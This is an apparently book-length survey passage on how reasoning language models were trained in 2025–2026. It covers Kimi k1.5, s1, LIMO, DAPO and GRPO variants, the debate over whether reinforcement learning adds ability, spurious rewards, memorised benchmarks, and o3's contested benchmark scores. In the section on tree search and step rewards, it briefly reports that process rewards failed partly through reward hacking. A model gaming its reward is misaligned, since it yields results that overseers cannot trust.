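Moonshot AI described its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same week that DeepSeek released R1. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported 77.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on MATH-500, close to R1's 79.8% and 97.3%. Unlike R1, the model could reason about images. Moonshot did not release the weights or disclose the number of parameters, but it described the training in more detail than Qwen did.

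Moonshot took particular care to remove training questions that a model could get right by guessing. It excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions, then had a model guess the answer to each remaining question without reasoning, and dropped the question if any of eight guesses was right. DeepSeek, by contrast, had trained R1-Zero on 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. For maths answers that can take several equivalent forms, such as $a^2 - 4$ and $(a+2)(a-2)$, Moonshot trained a reward model to reason before judging the answer. In spot checks, this model was right 98.5% of the time, against 84.4% for one that gave a score directly.

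After a small cold start, Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 with outputs of up to 128,000 tokens, four times R1-Zero's initial limit. One very long trace can delay a whole batch and leave other chips idle. Moonshot therefore used partial rollouts, which limit how much of a trace the model writes in one round. The software saves an unfinished trace, and the model continues it in the next round.

For each question $x$, the model writes $k$ outputs $o_1, \dots, o_k$, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with mean $\bar r$. The parameters then move in the direction

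$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[(r_j - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_j \mid x) \;-\; \frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_j \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_i}(o_j \mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The first term makes outputs with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. The second pulls the model back towards $\pi_{\theta_i}$, its state at the start of the round, with a strength set by $\tau$. The method is similar to GRPO and also needs no value model, but Moonshot's version doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it uses the squared penalty instead of clipping.

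Another reason Du and colleagues left out the value model was that it might discourage the reasoning model from learning to correct its mistakes. A perfect value model would give a mistaken step a lower value than a correct one, even if the reasoning model later corrected the error and reached the right answer. A reward for the final answer instead reinforces the whole trace, including the mistake and its correction. Du and colleagues did not test this hypothesis against a value model. ByteDance researchers later got good results from PPO with a value model trained in advance, so a value model does not necessarily prevent a model from learning to reason at length.

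### Penalising length and shortening the answers

Rewarding only the final answer let Kimi's traces grow very long, which made them expensive. Moonshot therefore added a length reward. If $\ell_i$ is the length of an output, and $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths among the outputs for that question, then

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

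A right answer earns $\lambda_i$, and a wrong one earns the lower of $\lambda_i$ and zero. For example, outputs of 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 tokens earn +0.5, +0.25 and −0.5 if all are right, and 0, 0 and −0.5 if all are wrong, so short wrong answers are not rewarded. The penalty slowed learning early in training, so Moonshot switched it on only later.

Moonshot also tried to pass what the model had learned from long traces to a version that answers briefly. It tested four methods:

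- averaging the weights of the long-reasoning model with those of a short-answer model;
- sampling eight outputs per question and fine-tuning on the shortest correct one;
- training on pairs, with the shortest correct output as the preferred one and longer outputs as the rejected ones;
- running a second phase of reinforcement learning with the length penalty and a lower limit on output length.

The last method gave the best trade-off. The resulting short model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens. GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason at length, scored 9.3%. The short model scored 16.7 points below the full Kimi k1.5, so shortening the traces reduced accuracy but kept much of the gain over GPT-4o.

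### A thousand examples and the word "Wait"

University researchers could not afford training runs on this scale, and some looked for the smallest recipe that would work. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started with 59,029 questions and collected a trace for each from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The team removed badly formatted samples and any question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could already solve. They then drew 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long traces.

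Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these traces took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The grader judged only 53.6% of the traces correct, so the model seems to have learned from them mostly a way of working through problems.

Choosing 1,000 samples at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered the AIME score by about 30% on average, and training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain.

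The team then used a technique it called budget forcing to control the length of the trace as the model wrote it. To shorten a trace, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking, which forces the model to answer from its reasoning so far. To lengthen one, the software blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait" instead. In the team's example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", but after the added "Wait" it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

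| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

The "Wait" trick became the best-known part of the paper, but it contributed much less than the fine-tuning. It raised the AIME score from 15 to 17 problems out of 30 in a single run, and added two correct answers out of 500 on MATH-500. The improvement flattened after about six forced continuations, and adding more could send the model into loops. The paper claims that s1 beat o1-preview by "up to 27%", which is the relative size of a 12.1-point lead on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, s1 was far behind o1-preview.

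*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) went further and attributed most, if not all, of s1's scaling curve to cutting traces short. Forcing a model to stop early lowers its accuracy, so accuracy rises with length even if the model never exceeds its normal performance. Adding "Wait" gave erratic results, with s1's score rising at the fourth repetition and falling at the fifth. This is a fair criticism of the curve, but it doesn't apply to the jump from 26.7% to 50.0%. The s1 team later replaced the Gemini traces with ones from R1, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) records, and its grader judged 63.0% of the new set correct.

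In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on even fewer examples, 817 problems with carefully chosen solutions. It scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH, compared with 6.5% and 59.2% for an earlier approach that used about a hundred times as much data. The earlier AIME score is below the 26.7% that Muennighoff and colleagues measured for the untouched model, so the older data had probably made the model worse. Ye and colleagues concluded that the model already had the ability and needed only a few good demonstrations to use it.

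The figure of 817 does not reflect most of the work. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems, removed those that a small maths model could solve, and then ran R1 and other strong reasoning models many times on the rest to find problems that even they often failed. Both projects also depended on a base model trained on a great deal of maths text, and s1 needed Google's reasoning model to write its traces. The projects made it cheap to copy an existing reasoning style into a good model, but they did not create that style.

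### DAPO: repairing GRPO in public

Researchers who tried to repeat DeepSeek's reinforcement learning had a harder time. *DAPO*, a paper by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua, reports that Qwen2.5-32B trained with ordinary GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47% from the same base model. The team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details. They worked through the problems one at a time and published their code and data.

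| Training method, each change added to the last | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore outputs cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalise overlong outputs gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Discard groups that are all right or all wrong | 50% |

DAPO changed the clipping limits to keep the model's attempts at a question from becoming nearly identical, at which point it stops finding new approaches. The usual limit of 20% mostly holds back rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to go further, while one at 0.9 has practically no ceiling. DAPO raised the upper limit to 28% but kept the lower one at 20%, because loosening the lower limit could drive the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

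The length changes are meant to reduce noise in the reward. Ordinary training penalises an output that reaches the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound. DAPO applies no length penalty up to 16,384 tokens, then raises it linearly to 1 at 20,480, so an output of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. It also weights all tokens equally, which removes GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers.

The team trained on 17,000 maths problems, all with whole-number answers. Where the original answer was an expression, a language model rewrote the question. For example, when the answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$, the rewritten question gave the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and asked for $k + m + n$, which is 19. Using whole numbers made checking the answers almost free of errors.

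DAPO passed DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps. Its 50% is an average over 32 runs, so it is steadier than s1's score, which comes from a single run. The table doesn't show the effect of each change by itself, because the team tested each one only on top of the earlier ones. The team also found that the reward on training problems was often only weakly correlated with accuracy on new problems.

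By the spring of 2025 there were several models with the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen ancestry and very different training.

| Model | Training | Examples or problems | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Imitating QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% |
| DAPO | Reinforcement learning | 17,000 | 50% |
| s1, with budget forcing | Imitating Gemini | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| LIMO | Imitating selected solutions | 817 | 57.1% |
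| Bespoke-32B | Imitating R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| R1-Distill | Imitating DeepSeek's larger model | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Cold start, then reinforcement learning | Not published | 79.5% |

The number of training examples is a poor predictor of the score. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B used training sets of the same size, but Bespoke-32B, which had R1 as its teacher, scored 20 points higher. Large sets were still useful, since R1-Distill, which used one, scored about 15 points higher than s1 and LIMO, which used small ones.

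### Why tree search and step rewards lost ground

After o1 came out, many researchers assumed that OpenAI had combined its language model with a search program, as DeepMind had done for the board game Go. Muennighoff and colleagues note that several early attempts to replicate o1 used Monte Carlo tree search. In this method, a program builds a tree of partial solutions, explores the most promising branches and uses the outcomes to improve its estimates of each branch's promise. Others expected that OpenAI had rewarded the model for each step of its reasoning.

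DeepSeek had tried both. For tree search, it prompted the model to mark off its reasoning in steps, which became the branches, and a value model chose which ones to extend. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers that the search found, and repeated the process. Guo and colleagues describe two obstacles:

- Go and chess offer a limited number of moves, but a language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens at each point, so the number of possible continuations grows far faster. DeepSeek capped how far each branch could extend, and the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions.
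- The search is only as good as the value model that guides it, and a value model that can judge half-finished reasoning is hard to train. AlphaGo improved because its value model kept improving. DeepSeek could not reproduce that cycle with text.

Process rewards had failed because of unclear steps, poor labels and reward hacking, and in large-scale training they did not help enough to justify the extra computation.

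Guo and colleagues say their failures don't show that either method is incapable of producing a good reasoning model. The stronger evidence that these methods aren't necessary is that R1 and Kimi k1.5 both came close to o1 without tree search or process rewards. DAPO also used neither, with more modest success. Qwen had listed process reward models among its interests in November, but in March it described only outcome-based rewards for QwQ-32B. These results don't reveal how OpenAI trained o1, but they removed the main reason for thinking that it must have needed something more elaborate.

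Du and colleagues suggested that a separate search program might be unnecessary because a long trace can itself contain a search, in which the model proposes an approach, judges it, gives up and goes back. QwQ-32B-Preview did this clumsily with the parentheses. Sampling separate attempts still helps, and majority voting raised R1's AIME 2024 score from 79.8% to 86.7%.

### What became of QwQ

In February 2025, weeks before releasing QwQ-32B, Qwen showed a larger model called QwQ-Max-Preview. Qwen had the model write its own announcement and published the traces with the text. The post promised to release QwQ-Max under an open licence, along with smaller models such as QwQ-32B. Qwen released QwQ-32B but never released QwQ-Max. In April, it released Qwen3, whose models could answer with or without a trace, so a separate name for reasoning models had little purpose.

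The last provider listed on OpenRouter's page for QwQ-32B-Preview (*Qwen*, 2024) stopped serving it on 23 October 2025. QwQ-32B is still available from Hugging Face, where it has been downloaded about 153,000 times in a single month.

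## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or brings out what was there, 2025 to 2026

LIMO's results suggested that a few good demonstrations can bring out an ability that the starting model already has. Other researchers were asking whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does the same. Some think RLVR teaches a model solutions that its base model could not reach, while others think it only makes solutions the base model could already reach more likely, an effect researchers call sharpening.

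Saying that a base model "could not reach" a solution has to mean that it could not reach it within some number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would produce any solution. The argument is about what a base model can find in a few hundred or a thousand attempts.

### Pass@k

Researchers measure this with pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is

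$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@100 is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99%. After training, the model always solves the first problem and never the second, so it scores 50% on both measures. A single attempt is now ten times as likely to succeed on average, but the model can no longer solve the second problem, which it almost always solved within 100 attempts before training.

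Testers don't know $p$, so they generate $n$ answers, at least as many as $k$, count the $c$ right ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With two right answers among ten, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models beat versions of themselves trained with reinforcement learning when both get enough attempts at each problem. For maths, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other groups had trained using GRPO, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models led when given few attempts, but the base models caught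 up at tens or hundreds of attempts and then pulled ahead. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Programming and image problems showed the same pattern.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B itself, on 2,000 competition problems from a set called Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
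|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps, which lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model, on only two problems. The trained model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own likeliest answers, which suggests that the base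 model could have written them.

Distillation gave a different result. A Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on traces from its own larger model had a higher pass@k than its base model at every $k$. Pass@k can therefore detect new ability, which appeared in these experiments when the model had a stronger teacher.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what current reinforcement learning can achieve, but their figures support a weaker claim. Models trained with three of the six algorithms they compared scored 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model at pass@256 on the new problems. Training therefore often narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but not always. The more consistent result is that pass@1 more than doubled while pass@256 hardly rose.

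### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts a right answer however the model reached it, so lucky guesses matter more as $k$ grows. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting it right at least once in 1,024 attempts, and a language model's guesses are better than random.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO model trained from it, and had a small DeepSeek reasoning model check every trace several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to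 1,024. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model. The difference was small on MATH-500, and there was none on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some traces themselves. Of six very hard AIME problems that the base model solved, five had at least one sound trace, compared with four of six for the trained model. Neither check is decisive, because Yue and colleagues used a smaller model and very few problems, while Wen and colleagues relied on an automatic judge that makes mistakes and might favour the style of trained models. The programming results are better evidence for Yue and colleagues, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

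Wen and colleagues also proved that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though it rewards only answers. Suppose 20% of a model's traces are sound, and that sound traces end in the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. The mean reward is then 0.26 and the standard deviation about 0.44. Sound traces get an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36, so training makes sound traces more common. The proof assumes that sound traces are right more often than unsound ones. It applies only to sound traces that the model already writes, so it shows how sharpening can improve reasoning but not that the reasoning is new.

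The model's reasoning improved more slowly than its answers. When the team repeated DAPO's training, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly, but after 180 steps a substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed traces.

### Longer training

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested had too little training. Their run lasted 450 steps on one subject, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on four. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, made this case by training for longer. According to Wen and colleagues, that team found new reasoning patterns but conceded some loss in pass@k. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron, another set of models, reported significant gains in pass@k for $k$ up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on recent LiveCodeBench problems.

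In the Omni-MATH experiment, more training steps made pass@256 worse, so training length alone probably isn't what matters. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation: hard problems add little to the average score during training but do the most to extend what a model can solve. Long training therefore helps most in unfamiliar subjects, where the base model struggles at first.

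### Self-correction before any reinforcement learning

DeepSeek had presented R1-Zero's habit of stopping to reconsider, its "aha moment", as a product of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues checked this by running DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's base model, on 500 MATH questions. They searched its answers for phrases such as "double-check" and had GPT-4o-mini confirm that the model was really reconsidering. The base model already did so fairly often. In one answer about Pascal's triangle it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly every base model they tested, including the Qwen2.5 family, showed some self-correction.

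R1-Zero reconsidered more often, but this did not reliably help. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question where it had reconsidered. On nearly half of these questions, answers with self-correction were no more accurate than those without it. Self-correction may still have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches, but this comparison can't show whether it did.

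The base model also limited how much reinforcement learning achieved. Reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.2-3B's average score on five maths tests only from 3.3% to 6.8%. When the team first trained the model on more maths text, the same reinforcement learning raised its score from 6.0% to 14.8%. When they also added question-and-answer pairs, the score after reinforcement learning reached 20.7%.

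### GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers

Longer traces are also weaker evidence of new ability than they appear, because GRPO's averaging over length favours long wrong answers and short right ones, whose tokens each get a larger share of the reward. Liu and colleagues found the same averaging in five widely used PPO programs, although it is not in the PPO formula. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derived the bias separately and tested it with two simpler training methods. The method that learned from both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than the one that learned only from right answers.

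When Liu and colleagues removed the averaging in Dr. GRPO, the model reached similar accuracy and its wrong answers became much shorter. But their figures for DeepSeek's models suggest that the bias explains only part of R1-Zero's growth in length. Right and wrong answers both became about eight times as long, with wrong answers growing from about 1,040 characters to 8,210 and right answers from 620 to 4,970. The bias alone should have shortened the right answers. Because a model can't identify its wrong answers in advance, some of the pressure to lengthen them may also have lengthened right answers, but longer traces probably also helped the model solve problems.

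GRPO's other distortion, the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions, seems milder. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial questions, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) found that these questions accounted for 17.0% of the total size of GRPO's updates, against 14.3% for Dr. GRPO. GRPO also made relatively faster progress on the hardest questions, which may be useful if training on hard problems is what expands the range of problems a model can solve.

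### Random rewards

Surprising evidence for sharpening came from rewards that carried no information about the right answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and varied only the reward rule. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 points |
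| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

For the wrong-answer reward, the team kept only questions where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. With random rewards, the model still improved when only one answer in a thousand was rewarded.

The effect mostly disappeared in other model families. OLMo-2-7B, whose training data is public, improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama models gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse. The team also tried two published methods that had improved Qwen models with very little supervision, and these usually failed on other models too.

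Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers and then made up the output, because it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for answers in ordinary language. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers containing code to 90% or more. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%. The same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

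Random rewards can strengthen a model's habits because of GRPO's clipping. On average, these rewards push each token's probability up as often as down. But once a probability has moved more than 20% from its earlier value, only pushes back towards that value still count. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1, so clipping only counteracts its falls. Tokens that were already likely therefore get a net push up, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. Without clipping, training no longer produced a consistent gain, though individual runs sometimes improved by chance.

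The choice of prompt probably accounts for some of the rest. Liu and colleagues had found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its official template, 0% with DeepSeek's and 69.0% with no template. The model trained on coin-toss rewards finished at about 70.8%, hardly better than the untrained model with no template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

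### Test problems that Qwen had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed another explanation, that Qwen2.5 had learned the test problems from its training text. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
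| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The general Qwen2.5-7B model was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question by asking whether $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, then gave the correct answer, 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. It could hardly have completed so many problems without having seen them before, and its failure on the newer tests also suggests that it had.

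This casts doubt on much of the low-cost research of early 2025. s1, LIMO, DAPO and QwQ-32B were all built on Qwen2.5's 32-billion-parameter model, which was probably trained on similar text. Their scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 may be too high, and comparisons between them are more reliable than the scores themselves.

Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, which it could not have memorised. Accurate rewards improved it steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They concluded that memorised answers were the main cause of the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new,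 and the team had to use a different reward that gave partial credit for close answers.

The cause of the gains from random rewards is still in dispute. A February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes them to clipping and says they do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, lists clipping, memorised tests and the strength of the starting model as rival explanations. It also cites work that found the clipping effect too small to explain the gains and found gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the result depended sharply on whether the prompt also contained instructions for solving a maths problem.

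On any of these explanations, random rewards cannot have taught Qwen mathematics, so they brought out something it already had. Correct rewards can do more. On AIME 2025, whose problems the model had not seen, they were clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Unlike the other rewards, they also led the model to use code more at first and then less as it got better at reasoning in ordinary language.

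### The 2026 evidence

By 2026 researchers had moved from asking whether training widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve to asking when it does each. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tracked 3,000 problems through training and found that the model was at risk of losing those the base model solves only rarely. A small group of attempts usually contains no right answer to such a problem, so training does nothing to protect the rare solution. The paper proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which outputs models favoured but not how they internally represented arithmetic errors.

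By contrast, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. The base model could probably have solved some of these with more attempts, since a problem it solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In a second, more convincing experiment, using only updates from the questions with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the base model's, while updates from easier questions could lower it. The fall that Yue and colleagues measured may therefore come from training on problems the model could already solve, and the average can fall even when the model learns to solve new problems.

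The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been trained to imitate written solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened the model's existing abilities.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared two kinds of training in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One only sharpened the model, making its most likely answers even more likely, while the other also rewarded correct answers. Sharpening alone was unstable and gave limited gains, and adding the reward made the gains larger and steadier. Rewarding correct answers therefore does more than make a model confident, though it may still work by selecting among solutions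 the model already had.

The best evidence for new ability comes from tasks that combine familiar skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (not the group that repaired PPO) in which models learned functions such as $f$ and $g$ separately, without seeing $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then helped them learn the combination and use it in new settings. *Composition-RL* (2026) found something similar with maths problems. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems was 40.3% after training on single problems and 69.4% after training on linked pairs. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58.5% and 78.4%.

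*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses arithmetic to explain how sharpening existing skills can produce a new ability. If a task has five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes the task with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability rises to $0.7^5$, or 17%. For a ten-step task, the success rate rises from about one in 170,000 attempts to one in 35. Before training, no plausible number of attempts would have reliably solved the ten-step task, although the model could already get each step right some of the time.

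Reinforcement learning can therefore train a model to solve problems that its base model would not solve in any realistic number of attempts. But most of the measured gains on standard maths tests come from making solutions the base model could already reach more likely, and the new abilities researchers have demonstrated are mostly new combinations of old skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tested tasks that need an unfamiliar operation as well as a new combination of skills. Models that had practised basic skills in one dimension transferred poorly to building a two-dimensional data structure, which required splitting a set of points in a way they had not learned.

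Nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and far less training than large companies can run. They show that reinforcement learning can add to a small model's abilities under the right conditions, but not how much it has added to those of the largest models.

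## Benchmark claims and independent checks, from o3 to late 2026

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 and released a model of that name the following April. Until then, outsiders knew o3 almost entirely through its benchmark scores, which were far above those of earlier models. Two of the organisations behind those benchmarks tested the released model and got much lower scores.

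### The December 2024 scores

| Test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78.0% | 87.7% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,891 | 2,727 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 32% | 87.5% |

Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, recorded these figures as OpenAI presented them. The o1 figures for AIME and GPQA match OpenAI's September results for a majority vote over 64 attempts, which were higher than its single-attempt scores. Willison's description of the charts doesn't include the number of attempts for o3, so how far it led on equal terms is unclear. A score of 96.7% on AIME is 29 problems out of 30, which left almost no room for higher scores to separate later models.

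The result on ARC-AGI-1 was more surprising. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the test to measure how well a system copes with problems unlike any it has seen. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced a harder version, every task is unique and requires no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects. Ordinary people can solve the tasks without training. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

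The foundation that runs the test published the details in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It ran o3 twice on 100 tasks that it does not publish:

| Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

The higher-scoring o3 run gained 11.8 points over the other by using about 170 times as much computation. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer traces. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. Its cost estimates for o3 use the later price of o3-pro, a related model, because o3 had no price in December.

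OpenAI had also trained this o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. The 100 test tasks were different, but the model had already been trained on their format and the kinds of rules they use. ARC Prize had no version without this training for comparison. It still called the result a genuine breakthrough, which was reasonable because the 6-sample score was more than double o1's best.

ARC Prize speculated that o3 searched through possible thinking traces and used a second model to judge them. This idea lost support when DeepSeek-R1 came out a month later.

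### Who owned FrontierMath

OpenAI also announced that o3 had scored a little over 25% on FrontierMath, where models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored below 2% (Fortune, 2025). The research institute Epoch AI had introduced this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and software can check the answers. The easiest quarter are about as hard as olympiad problems, while the hardest quarter would usually need an expert in the relevant branch of mathematics. The problems were new and unpublished, so they could not have been in a model's training text.

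OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who contributed to it did not know. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, brought this to wider attention. Its author believed most contributors expected that the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the problems and solutions. The exception was a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with contributors.

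OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. But a company can benefit from access to a test without training on it. If it tries ten versions of a model on the test and announces the best one, some of that version's lead will be luck. The LessWrong author had heard second-hand that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which could include this kind of selection. There is no evidence that OpenAI inflated the o3 score this way, but nobody outside the company could rule it out because the 50 problems with withheld solutions were not ready.

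### The April 2025 retests

On 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released o3, Epoch published its own results, in which the released model solved about 10% of FrontierMath. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had cited a score over 25% in December, but OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) treats the gap as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely.

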